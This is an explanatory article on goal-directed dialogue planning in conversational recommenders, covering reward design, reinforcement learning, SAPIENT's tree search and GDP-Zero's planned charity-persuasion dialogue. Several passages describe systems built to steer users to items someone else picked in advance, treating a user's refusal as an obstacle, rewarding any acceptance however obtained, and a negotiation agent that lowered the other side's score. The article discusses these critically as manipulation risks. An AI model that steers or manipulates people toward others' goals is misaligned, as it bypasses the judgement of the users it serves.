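# Goal-directed dialogue planning in conversational recommender systems and the risk of manipulation

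## What is a conversational recommender, and what does it plan?

A conversational recommender is a program that learns what a person wants by talking with them and suggests items, such as films, restaurants or clothes, in the same conversation. Most other recommender systems record what a user clicks or buys and show a ranked list. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2020) defines a conversational recommender system as software that "supports its users in achieving recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue". The dialogue helps most where past behaviour is a poor guide. A shop may have no record of what someone looks for in a phone, and a purchase history doesn't show current circumstances, such as who is coming to dinner tonight.

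*A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2011) uses a short invented conversation to explain the idea behind the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken restaurant guide. A diner asks where she should eat tonight, and the advisor asks what type of food she would like. She asks what types there are, hears a few, and decides she wants a cheap Indian place. When the advisor asks about parking, she says she doesn't care, as long as the restaurant is in Palo Alto. Nothing fits, so the advisor offers to drop the price limit. She refuses and switches to Chinese. She turns down the first restaurant the advisor names and accepts the second.

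At almost every turn, the advisor could have made a different move. It could have asked about an attribute (a property such as cuisine, price or parking), recommended something straight away, explained a term or a suggestion, or just chatted to keep her interested. A dialogue plan is a sequence of such moves, chosen for its expected outcome.

### Why the best move now can be the wrong one

Researchers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. The state is the information the system has so far, such as that the diner wants Chinese food in Palo Alto and has rejected one restaurant. An action is the system's next move. A transition is the change in the state after her reply, as when her "no" removes a restaurant from the candidates. A reward is a number used in training to measure how good an outcome was.

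The designers choose those numbers. In *Unified Conversational Recommendation Policy Learning via Graph-based Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) gave their system a reward of 1 when the user accepted a recommendation and −0.1 when the user rejected one. Asking about an attribute brought a reward of 0.01 if the user wanted that attribute and −0.1 if not, and running out of turns brought −0.3. These rewards don't depend on how the dinner turns out.

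A dialogue policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next move from the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $T$ is the last turn. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an acceptance three turns from now counts about 0.86 times as much as one now.

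Suppose fifty restaurants still fit the diner's wishes, ten in each of five towns, and each is equally likely to be the one she wants. The system can show ten at a time, and she will accept two more turns. With the rewards above, recommending now succeeds one time in five, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Asking which town she prefers earns 0.01, so a greedy system, one that takes the best immediate reward, recommends. If she says no, it recommends ten of the remaining forty, and the expected total for the two turns is about 0.26 (leaving out the penalty for running out of turns). If the system asks about the town first, it can then show all ten restaurants there, including the one she wants, for a total of about 1.01.

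Those two totals are value estimates: the total future reward expected from a given point in the conversation. When the estimate is for a particular move in a particular state, it goes by the name of Q-value, and the best achievable Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q^*(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

A move's value is its own reward plus the discount factor times the value of the best next move. In the fifty-restaurant case, recommending right away is the better choice only if the designer sets the discount factor below about 0.13.

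Experiments support the arithmetic, at least with simulated users. *Estimation-Action-Reflection* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2020) tested Abs Greedy, a method that recommends at every turn and never asks questions. It led at first, while its rivals were still asking questions, and then fell behind. Within fifteen turns, it found the right business in 27% of conversations built from Yelp reviews, compared with 92% for a fixed rule that picks the most informative question and 97% for EAR, the paper's trained policy. So most of the gain on Yelp came from asking questions at all, and little came from learning when to ask. But each Yelp question offered a menu of options, and one answer could rule out most of the candidates. On music artists from LastFM, with yes-or-no questions, the same three methods scored 21%, 29% and 43%, and training made a larger difference.

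### Practising on simulated diners

A real system doesn't start out knowing the odds that a user will accept each restaurant, so it has to estimate the value of its moves from experience. One way is to use rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the conversation, run to its end or to a set depth. In one rollout, the system might ask which town the user wants, the user answers "Palo Alto", the system shows ten restaurants, and the user accepts one. The system estimates the value of a move by averaging the rewards of many rollouts that start with it.

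Few companies would let an untrained system talk to their customers. Sun and Zhang (2018), in *Conversational Recommender System*, instead trained theirs on a user simulator, a program that plays the diner. The simulator usually takes a record of a real person's visit to a restaurant and treats that restaurant as the one the diner is looking for. It opens with one of the restaurant's attributes, answers every question truthfully from its other attributes, and accepts a list of recommendations only if the restaurant is on it. In the Deng and EAR experiments, the simulator gives up after fifteen turns.

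Such a user is far easier to satisfy than a person. Sun and Zhang's system succeeded in 85% of simulated conversations. When crowd workers studied a Yelp user's past visits and chatted with the system on that user's behalf, it succeeded in only 30 of 104 conversations (29%). A fixed rule succeeded in 23 of 104 with the same kind of worker, so the system's trained policy did slightly better, though the sample was small.

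### Three settings

In most of the planning research described so far, the system asks about attributes from a list that its designers drew up in advance. It fills in templates, so it never has to interpret free speech. *Interactive Path Reasoning on Graph for Conversational Recommendation* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which each "yes" removes every item that lacks the attribute, while a "no" only stops the system from asking about that attribute again. Because the data cannot separate dislike from indifference, the system treats a diner who hates seafood the same as one who has no view on it. The setting also assumes that users arrive with clear preferences about everything on the list, unlike the Palo Alto diner, who had to ask what the options were and changed cuisine halfway through.

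Free conversation with a language model doesn't restrict what either the user or the system can say. Users can change their request, criticise a suggestion or ask a question at any turn. Commercial examples include ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), language models with no extra training can beat systems trained specifically for conversational recommendation.

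A fluent system must still choose its next move, and that choice is harder in free conversation. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that asking a question works only for features the user already has a view on, such as price. For other features the user needs to see examples first, and for technical ones, such as the type of fabric, the user needs an explanation. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and none could answer all ten questions directly. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it does not show that people would stand by what they wrote.

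The same team built a shopping test with simulated users who learn in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received the user's full list of preferences at the start. When it had to help the user form those preferences over five turns, the user ended up with the right item 28% of the time. None of the five models tested, all frontier models when selected, got above 56% in any product category under this second condition.

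In target-driven recommendation, someone fixes the item before the conversation starts, and the system has to lead the user to accept it. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *Follow Me*, call this "proactive" and call systems that wait for users to reveal their wishes "reactive". They justify the proactive approach on the grounds that people may have no clear preferences about things they have never come across. For example, a target-driven restaurant guide might start with Mandarin Gourmet as its target and choose its questions and small talk to persuade the diner to eat there.

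### The item the user wants and the item the seller chose

One system may ask a diner about cuisine to find a restaurant she wants, while another tries to get her to agree to Mandarin Gourmet, which someone else chose in advance. The two conversations could be almost identical. If both end in a "yes", both count toward the success rate, the share of conversations that end in whatever the designers defined as success.

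The difference is easy to miss because the term "target item" is used in both settings. For Deng and colleagues, it means the restaurant in the simulated user's record, which the user knows and the system has to find. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the system starts with the target and the user doesn't know it. A refusal therefore has a different effect in each case. When the system is looking for the diner's restaurant, her "no" narrows the search by removing the rejected restaurant from the list. When the target is fixed, her "no" is an obstacle to overcome, and the system continues toward the same restaurant.

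Target-driven systems also fit the standard definitions poorly. The definition by Jannach and colleagues includes helping users with their goals. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) quotes another, from a survey by Gao and colleagues, in which the system elicits users' preferences and acts on their current needs. Leading a user to a preselected product meets either definition only if the product happens to suit them.

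There may often be no settled wish for a system to find. People partly make up their minds during the conversation, as Jannach and colleagues note and the sweater study suggests, and whoever supplies the examples and explanations influences the result. This blurs the line, but we can still ask whether the recommendation would have changed if the diner had wanted something else. The Adaptive Place Advisor's suggestions changed when she switched from Indian to Chinese food, whereas a system with a fixed target would recommend the same thing whatever she wanted.

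Commercial interest alone doesn't put a system on the seller's side of that line. Sun and Zhang described theirs as a "sales agent" and compared its success rate to a shop's conversion rate, but they didn't give it a particular restaurant to sell. Its simulated users accepted only the restaurant they were looking for, so the system could earn the reward for success only by finding it. Real customers can accept things they did not come for, and a system rewarded for acceptance is rewarded in those cases too. Leading someone to an item chosen in advance isn't automatically wrong, since she may be glad of it. It is a separate and disputed question when such steering amounts to manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits her judgement.

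### From fixed rules to learned policies

Jannach and colleagues trace the idea of a conversational recommender to the late 1970s, when Elaine Rich envisioned a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes before suggesting a book. Later systems mostly used forms and buttons, or scripted dialogues. Researchers still use simple strategies such as Abs Greedy and Max Entropy as baselines. Max Entropy, the fixed rule in the Yelp comparison above, asks the question with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose answer is most uncertain. If half the remaining restaurants have parking, a question about parking has an entropy of one bit; if one in fifty does, the entropy is about 0.14 bits.

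Sun and Zhang's system, CRM, replaced the rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, it succeeded only slightly more often than a rule that asked about everything (85.0% against 84.4%), but it took 3.7 turns instead of 4.4 because it learned to stop asking once it had enough information. CRM recommended only once per conversation. EAR allowed repeated attempts and gave its policy the recommender's estimates, such as how many candidates were left. SCPR, the 2020 path-reasoning system, treated the conversation as a walk across a graph that links users, items and attributes, and trained its policy only to decide between asking and recommending. Deng and colleagues' UNICORN then used a single policy to decide what to ask, what to recommend, and when to do each.

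Progress was uneven. Deng and colleagues tested these methods on a version of the Yelp data with 590 separate attributes. With so many possible questions, the earlier learned policies, CRM and EAR, each succeeded only about 18% of the time. That was slightly below Abs Greedy and well below Max Entropy, an untrained rule that succeeded 40% of the time. SCPR reached 49% and UNICORN 52%.

Nearly all of these comparisons use simulated users. For *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Mahmud, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for studies that measured how people experience these systems, from scripted ones to those built on language models, and found 23 that met their criteria.

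Language models have since come to write much of the wording, and other researchers have turned to search for planning. Du, Peng and Ning (2024) object in *SAPIENT* that policies like UNICORN's choose from the current state without exploring what might follow. A Q-value does reflect future outcomes, but only as a learned average. SAPIENT's training adds Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the conversation and favours the branches that turn out well.

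## How does tree search train a recommender to plan several turns ahead?

SAPIENT consists of two programs, an agent and a planner. The agent holds the conversation and decides at each turn whether to ask a question or recommend an item, and which one. During training, the planner simulates the same conversation with a simulated user many times, picks the version with the highest total reward, and gives it to the agent as an example to imitate. After training, the agent talks to users without the planner's search. Du and colleagues published the final version of the paper in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

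### What the agent knows and what it can do

The state of a conversation consists of three lists:

$$s_t = (\mathcal{P}_t^+,\; \mathcal{P}_t^-,\; \mathcal{V}_t^-)$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_t^+$ contains the attribute values that the user has accepted by turn $t$, and $\mathcal{P}_t^-$ contains those the user has rejected. An attribute value is one option under an attribute, such as "medium" under price range. The set $\mathcal{V}_t^-$ contains the rejected items. The state needs no list of accepted items, because the conversation ends as soon as the user accepts one.

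Du and colleagues illustrate this with a diner who first asks for a medium-priced restaurant. The system records "medium" as an accepted value and "low", "high" and "premium" as rejected ones. It then asks what star rating she wants. She picks four and five, so it adds one, two and three to the rejected values. It suggests Pappadeaux Seafood Kitchen, she says no, and it records the restaurant as the first rejected item.

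After each reply, the system updates its list of candidates. A restaurant stays on the list if it has the value the diner opened with, has none of the values she rejected, and isn't one she has already turned down. The published rule also requires at least one accepted value, but the opening value always meets that condition. So only the diner's rejections shorten the list, while her acceptances affect how the system ranks the restaurants that remain.

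The Yelp data contain 70,311 businesses and 590 attribute values, and a search tree with a branch for each of them would be far too large. SAPIENT therefore first picks the type of action, ask or recommend, and then the particular question or restaurants. The tree branches only on the type, which leaves at most $2^{15}$, or 32,768, sequences in a conversation of fifteen turns. *Towards Hierarchical Policy Learning for Conversational Recommendation with Hypergraph-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already described a two-step system, in which a separate "director" decides between asking and recommending.

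In SAPIENT, a different neural network handles each step. The policy network gives the probability of each action type $o_t$:

$$\pi_\phi(o_t \mid s_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\pi(\mathbf{s}_t)\big)$$

The Q-network then estimates the Q-value of every specific action $a_t$ of that type:

$$Q_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, o_t) = \mathrm{MLP}_A(\mathbf{s}_t \,\|\, \mathbf{a}_t) + \mathrm{MLP}_V(\mathbf{s}_t)$$

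The bold letters are vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the state and the action, and the double bar joins two of them end to end. Each MLP is a small two-layer network, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. $\mathrm{MLP}_V$ estimates how promising the conversation is at this point, whatever the system does next, and $\mathrm{MLP}_A$ estimates how much better or worse a particular action makes it. The system either asks a multiple-choice question built from the highest-scoring values of one attribute or recommends the ten highest-scoring items.

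The vector $\mathbf{s}_t$ contains more information than the three lists. The system computes it from a graph of all recorded links between users, items and attribute values, and from two smaller graphs of what the user has accepted and rejected in the current conversation. The agent therefore has the user's history from the start. In one test conversation, a user who had visited Thai restaurants was looking for a nightlife venue. SAPIENT asked three questions and succeeded with its first recommendation, without having to ask about Thai food.

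### Scoring a conversation

SAPIENT uses the same rewards as UNICORN. For a multiple-choice question, the reward is the sum of 0.01 for each option the user accepts and −0.1 for each one the user rejects. The star-rating question led to two acceptances and three rejections, so its reward is 2 × 0.01 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.28. The rejected seafood restaurant gives a reward of −0.1. Suppose the diner then accepts a restaurant from the next list, which gives a reward of 1.

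Let $R_t$ be the discounted total of the rewards from turn $t$ to the end of the conversation. With SAPIENT's discount factor of 0.999, the total from the question onward is

$$-0.28 + 0.999 \times (-0.1) + 0.999^2 \times 1 \approx 0.618$$

From the rejected recommendation onward it is about 0.899, and for the last turn alone it is 1.

The question has the lowest immediate reward of the three turns, even below the failed recommendation. The whole loss comes from its three rejections, although those are the answers that shortened the list of candidates. A greedy system would never ask the question. To judge whether it is worth asking, a system has to compare how the conversation goes with and without it.

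These rewards penalise rejections much more than extra turns. If the system had skipped the question, shown three lists that the diner rejected, and succeeded with the fourth, the conversation would total about 0.697, which is more than 0.618 despite taking one more turn. The discount factor is so close to 1 that an acceptance on the fifteenth turn is still worth 0.986 when discounted to the first turn, although Du and colleagues describe the aim as success in as few turns as possible.

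### Growing the tree

The search tree starts from the user's opening request. Each node is a state with two branches, one for asking and one for recommending. The planner keeps a value estimate, $q(s_t, o_t)$, for each branch and a visit count, $V(s_t)$, for each node. It runs 20 simulations for each user. Each simulation is one complete conversation and has four stages: selection, expansion, simulation and back-propagation.

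Selection starts at the root and follows the existing branches downward. At each node, the planner takes the action type with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(o) = q(s_t, o) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln V(s_t)}{V(s_o)}}$$

Here $o$ is either asking or recommending, and $s_o$ is the node it leads to. This is the UCT formula (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the standard selection rule in MCTS. The first term favours the action with the better results so far. The second is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. An action's bonus shrinks each time the planner takes that action, and grows slowly while the planner keeps choosing the other. The exploration factor $w$ sets the size of the bonus. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) gives the same formula for conversation planning in general, except that it counts how often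 the planner has taken each action instead of how often it has visited each node. The two counts are equal in SAPIENT's tree because each action type leads to a single node.

Some invented numbers show how this works. The planner has visited a node ten times. It asked a question on six of those visits, with a value estimate of 0.55, and recommended on the other four, with an estimate of 0.50. With SAPIENT's setting of $w = 1.5$, the scores are

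$$\text{ask: } 0.55 + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{6}} \approx 1.479 \qquad \text{recommend: } 0.50 + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{4}} \approx 1.638$$

Asking has done slightly better so far, but the planner recommends because four tries are weak evidence and the bonus compensates for that. With $w$ below about 0.36, the planner would have asked again. The Q-network supplies its top ten restaurants without using the tree.

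When the path reaches a leaf, a node with no branches yet, the expansion stage begins. The planner adds two branches, one for each type of action. Each branch's starting value is the highest Q-value that the Q-network assigns to any specific action of that type, so the search starts from what the agent has already learned.

The simulation stage is a rollout from that node. The policy network picks the action types, the Q-network picks the questions and items, and the user simulator answers, until the user accepts an item or fifteen turns have passed.

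In the back-propagation stage, the planner works its way back up the path. It adds one to the visit count of every node and moves each value estimate toward the total that followed:

$$q(s_t,o_t) \leftarrow q(s_t,o_t) + \frac{R_t - q(s_t,o_t)}{V(s_t)}$$

An unpleasant question can therefore receive a high value. In the star-rating conversation, the branch for asking is credited with 0.618 instead of −0.28 because the total includes the acceptance two turns later.

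Suppose the diner at the invented node rejects the ten restaurants and then accepts one from the next list. The total is 0.899, and the node now has 11 visits. The new estimate for recommending is 0.50 + (0.899 − 0.50)/11, or about 0.536. On the next visit, recommending would score about 1.575 and asking would score about 1.498, so the planner would recommend again.

The usual update, used in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning and Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2020), divides by the number of times the planner has tried that action at that node, not by all visits to the node. The planner has now tried recommending five times, so this rule would give 0.50 + 0.399/5, or about 0.580, which is the average of the five results. SAPIENT's published rule changes the estimate more slowly, especially for actions the planner rarely takes.

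SAPIENT's rule also keeps more of the starting value, which is the Q-network's initial guess. The usual rule divides by 1 the first time an action is tried, so the first result completely replaces that guess. With SAPIENT's rule, an action first tried on the second visit to a node still gets half its estimate from the guess. This could help once the Q-network is good, but its guesses are poor early in training. Du and colleagues compare the rule to stochastic gradient ascent, a method that improves an estimate in small steps, but don't explain the choice of divisor.

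### Learning from the best of twenty

After 20 simulations, the planner keeps the conversation with the highest total. The system stores its turns in a memory that holds up to 10,000 of them, and trains both networks on batches from that memory. The policy network learns by imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\phi(o_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the actions the recommender took in the best conversation. If the recommender asked a question at some point in that conversation, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gave asking a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gave 0.2.

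The Q-network learns from the Bellman equation. Training reduces the squared difference between the equation's two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,o_t) - r_t - \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q_{\bar\theta}(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1},o_{t+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

$Q_{\bar\theta}$ is an older copy of the same network. The system updates it only occasionally, so that the target stays fixed between updates while the network learns.

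Better networks produce better simulations, which give the networks better conversations to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through the same kind of loop, called self-training, and Jang and colleagues applied it to dialogue in 2020. Their two agents negotiate over books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. A model that had learned only from human negotiations scored an average of 5.47 out of 10 against a copy of itself. Tree search raised its score to 8.54. The researchers then trained the model on the dialogues that search had produced, and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, the model scored 8.57 without search. The other side's average score, which was not part of the reward, fell from 5.44 to 4.12.

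A network can learn much of what search would provide, and SAPIENT depends on this. In conversation, its trained agent chooses each action from the current state alone, as UNICORN does. It looks ahead only in the sense that it was trained on conversations selected for their outcomes.

However, selecting the single best conversation relies on hindsight that the recommender won't have with a new diner. The planner replays the same simulated diner 20 times, basing her answers on the same record, and then picks the conversation that worked best for her. Suppose 100 simulated diners reach the same state. For 30 of them, the top ten restaurants include one they will accept, so their best conversation recommends at once and earns 1. For the other 70, the best conversation asks a question like the one about stars and then succeeds, earning a total of 0.719.

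An agent that imitates these 100 conversations learns to ask with 70% probability. If it always takes the more likely action, it always asks first and earns 0.719 on average. Recommending first would earn more (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.618 ≈ 0.733), because the penalty for a failed list is only 0.1 and the system can still ask afterwards. The difference is tiny here, but it would matter more where a guess that usually works occasionally ruins the whole conversation.

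The negotiation system handles this better by guessing the other side's goals before each simulation. It draws each guess from a probability distribution that it updates as the dialogue goes on, so its value estimates average over the goals the other side might have. In tests by Jang and colleagues, search with updated guesses scored 8.54, compared with 8.14 for search that assumed the other side shared the agent's goals.

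Discarding 19 conversations out of 20 is also wasteful. SAPIENT-e, a cheaper variant, trains on all of them. Many are poor, so the agent can't simply imitate every one. Instead, the system ranks them by total reward and trains the policy network to make the better ones more likely than the worse ones. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the network gives to the full sequence of asks and recommendations in the conversation ranked $n$. It is the product of the network's probabilities at each turn. The loss is

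$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p_n}{\sum_{j=n}^{N} p_j}\right]$$

This comes from the Plackett–Luce model, a statistical model of rankings. If we drew the conversations from a hat one by one, and a higher $p_n$ meant a higher chance of being drawn next, the product would be the probability of drawing them in the right order, best first. For example, if three conversations have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, from best to worst, the right order has a probability of 0.2/0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39. If training raises the best conversation's probability to 0.4, the right order has a probability of 0.375 and the loss falls to about 0.98. The Q-network keeps its old loss but also learns from all 20 conversations.

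### What search adds

Du and colleagues tested SAPIENT against nine other methods on four datasets: businesses from Yelp, music artists from LastFM, books from Amazon and films from MovieLens. Of the nine, the system from *HutCRS* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which tracks the user's interests through the conversation, had the highest success rate. The table gives the share of simulated users who accepted a recommendation within fifteen turns.

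| Dataset | HutCRS | SAPIENT without planner | SAPIENT-e | SAPIENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.8% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| LastFM | 90.0% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| Amazon-Book | 63.8% | 65.0% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| MovieLens | 90.2% | 86.0% | 92.8% | 93.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable to those in earlier papers. UNICORN, for example, reached 43.8% on Yelp here and 52% in its own paper. The simulated users here answer multiple-choice questions and accept a list if it contains any item from their record. How well they represent real people is a separate problem.

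The column without the planner shows the same agent trained on conversations sampled from its own policy, as in UNICORN. On Yelp, that agent did slightly worse than HutCRS, so SAPIENT's lead there came from the planner, not from its graphs and networks. On MovieLens, that agent was about four points behind HutCRS, and adding the planner put it ahead.

Du and colleagues report that SAPIENT improves on the best rival by an average of 9.1% in relative terms, which is equivalent to 5.75 percentage points. The gain was largest on Yelp (9.4 points) and Amazon-Book (8.0), where SAPIENT's conversations took nine or ten turns on average, and only 2.8 points on both LastFM and MovieLens. Du and colleagues conclude that planning matters more in longer conversations. That is plausible, but the best rival had already reached 90% on LastFM and MovieLens, so there was also less room for improvement.

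Some results were nearly tied. On LastFM, SAPIENT scored 0.398 on a measure that rewards showing the right item early, while MCMIPL, an older system built around multiple-choice questions, scored 0.396. The difference was not statistically significant. SAPIENT-e scored only 0.358 on that measure, and on MovieLens it needed slightly more turns than MCMIPL (3.76 against 3.61).

It is less clear how much of the planner's success comes from searching a tree and how much from keeping the best of 20 conversations. Du and colleagues can't separate the two effects because they didn't test an agent that plays 20 conversations without a tree and learns from the best one. Success rates rose as the number of simulations went from 1 to 20 and then levelled off. When they varied the exploration factor $w$, performance dropped at 0, which means no exploration, but held steady up to 5, which makes the planner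 explore far more and rely far less on its earlier results. They attribute this to the size of the tree, since trying everything takes little computation when each node has only two branches. In a tree this small, careful selection may matter less than trying both options often enough.

Two other tests replaced one network at a time. On Yelp, choosing at random between asking and recommending cut success to 51.9%, about the same as without the planner, while replacing the Q-network with a rule based on entropy cut it to 58.2%. On LastFM, the entropy rule hurt more, with 80.8% success against 89.4% for the random choice. LastFM has 8,438 attribute values, against Yelp's 590, so it makes sense that choosing what to ask matters more there than deciding when to recommend.

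The same laboratory later tested looking ahead more cleanly, again with simulated users. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) built CUP, a system that searches during the conversation through moves proposed by a language model. They compared it with a version that chose the move expected to give the most information on the next turn. Looking several turns ahead raised success from 65.2% to 82.1% when the task was to find one beauty product among 300 in five turns, and by 13 to 18 points on three other datasets. Both versions used the same language model and the same measure of information, so the difference comes from the search over several turns.

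SAPIENT's trained agent often asks two questions in a row and then makes two recommendations. After a failed recommendation, it typically asks one more question before trying again. On LastFM it typically asks two, which Du and colleagues attribute to that dataset's large number of attribute values. A designer could have written these patterns as rules, but would have had to guess the right number of questions for each dataset.

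Search makes training slower. On a single graphics processor, SAPIENT took 38 hours to train on Yelp, compared with 14 for HutCRS, and across the four datasets it took 2.3 to 2.7 times as long. The simulations only run the networks and don't update them, which keeps training from taking 20 times as long. SAPIENT-e trained in 16 hours on Yelp, and its success rate was one percentage point lower than SAPIENT's there and 3.6 points lower on Amazon-Book. For most purposes, it is the better choice. Once trained, both versions respond about as fast as competing systems, and their networks are small, with 1.3 to 6.5 million parameters.

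### Limits

Du and colleagues acknowledge that planning with only two types of action is coarse. The tree search can't compare recommending five-star places with recommending three-star places, because both count as "recommend". The system also works best for users with a history. For new users, Du and colleagues suggest switching off the graph of past links. For items without ready-made attributes, they suggest grouping the items by their descriptions.

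They also concede that a simulator may miss much of how people behave. Under "potential risk", they name bias and fairness, and suggest debiasing algorithms. They don't mention manipulation, even though every acceptance earns the same reward, however the system obtained it. Rewarding every acceptance equally matters little in their experiments, since the simulated users accept only items from their own records.

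The last limit is that SAPIENT relies on templates for its language, as its predecessors did. Du and colleagues planned to combine the planner with a language model, and a different team has since tried something similar. In *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced SAPIENT's three lists with a record of the conversation kept by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. On ReDial, a set of conversations about films, this version succeeded with 38% of simulated users. ChatCRS, a language-model recommender with no tree search, succeeded with 44%, and the team's own system, DREAMS, with 56%. DREAMS also uses tree search, but over a structured record of the user's likes and dislikes.

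Of the seven existing systems in that comparison, the adapted SAPIENT was the best at deciding whether to ask or recommend, the one decision its tree plans, though it still got this wrong 44% of the time. But when users gave a reason for rejecting a film, it failed to act on the reason in 31% of cases, compared with 12% for ChatCRS. A rival team made the adaptation, so it may not show SAPIENT at its best. Still, the results suggest that in free conversation, planning when to ask is of limited use if the system can't keep track of the answers.

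## How do language models plan a free conversation?

A tree search plans each step from the simulated replies before it. This worked for SAPIENT because its simulated diner could answer only from a fixed record. In free conversation a person can say almost anything, and a language model simulating that person produces only one of the possible replies.

A chatbot that asks people to give to a charity might plan its next message by simulating the conversation. The planner tries an appeal to emotion, and the model playing the donor happens to answer that she gave last week. Hardly anyone would say this, but an ordinary search stores the reply in its tree and builds every branch below it on the assumption that the donor has already given. Running more simulations of those branches doesn't help, because they all start from the same unlikely reply.

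### Storing moves instead of words

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, built GDP-Zero, a planner that avoids this problem and needs no training. They had tried to train a planner on PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children, 300 of which have labelled moves. At best, their classifiers predicted the persuader's next move correctly only 18% to 25% of the time, because persuaders differ and the data contain no single right move to learn.

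GDP-Zero chooses among seven moves: appeals to logic, emotion or the charity's credibility, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". Its search is open-loop: a node stores only the sequence of moves leading to it, such as a greeting, then an appeal to credibility, then a request. The first three times the search passes through a node, the language model writes new words for both speakers. After that, the search picks one of the three versions at random. A node's value is therefore an average over different conversations with the same moves, and an odd reply affects only some of them.

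With three versions per node, one odd reply can still account for a third of the average. Open-loop search also can't represent a plan such as "ask for money if she sounds warm, otherwise answer her doubts", because the warm and the doubtful donor share a node. GDP-Zero partly compensates by searching again after every real reply.

The planner uses one language model, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, for every task. The model generates a next move 15 times, and the planner adds one to each possible move's count so that none has a probability of zero. A move generated nine times gets a probability of 10/22, or 45%, and a move never generated gets about 5%. The model then writes the chatbot's lines and the donor's replies.

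The language model also estimates the chance of success, so the planner does not have to simulate the conversation to its end. The planner adds the question "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" and has the model answer ten times as the donor. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. The estimate is the average of these scores. For example, three donations, four positive reactions, two neutral ones and one refusal give 0.4.

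To decide which branch to follow, GDP-Zero uses a formula called PUCT. In slightly simpler notation, the paper prints it as

$$\text{PUCT}(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(s, b)}}{1 + N(s, a)}$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the average value that followed move $a$ at node $s$, and $N(s, a)$ is how many times the search has made that move there. The sum counts all the moves made from the node, and $w$ is the exploration factor, which Yu and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the search has made ten moves from a node: three appeals to emotion with an average value of 0.4, two appeals to logic, and one each of the other five. Another appeal to emotion scores 0.4 + 3.16/4, or about 1.19. If the one greeting had a value of 0, a second greeting scores 3.16/2, or about 1.58, so the search ranks the greeting above another appeal to emotion.

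A greeting is an odd choice in the middle of a conversation, and the formula is probably missing a factor. AlphaGo Zero multiplies the bonus by the probability the model assigned to the move. A probability of 5% would cut the greeting's bonus from 1.58 to about 0.07. Without that factor, the 15 proposals have no effect on which branch the search follows, and a search of ten simulations would do little more than try each move once.

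When the search ends, GDP-Zero makes the move it tried most often at the root and reuses the simulated wording that had the highest value.

Most of the benefit of GDP-Zero's planning comes from regenerating the replies during the search. When GDP-Zero ran 20 simulations per turn, ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its replies to those of the original human persuaders in 91.1% of comparisons. The figure was 88.1% when Yu and colleagues stored the replies in the tree instead of regenerating them, and 87.2% for replies that ChatGPT wrote without planning.

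### What the charity trials found

Yu and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare replies with and without planning at 154 points in 20 conversations. With 50 simulations per turn, ChatGPT preferred the planned reply in 59.32% of comparisons, but the search took 740 seconds per reply. Ten simulations took 36 seconds and brought almost no gain (50.86%). Raising the starting value of untried moves from 0 to 0.25 lifted the ten-simulation figure to 57.79% in the same 36 seconds, an improvement close to that from the twentyfold increase in computing time. A starting value of 0.5 gave 53.03%.

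Planning helped more with reluctant people. The judge preferred GDP-Zero's reply 70.59% of the time after a negative reaction from the person and 59.26% of the time after a positive one. The first figure may be based on very few turns, since 12 out of 17 gives the same percentage. Yu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps the chatbot address all of a person's concerns.

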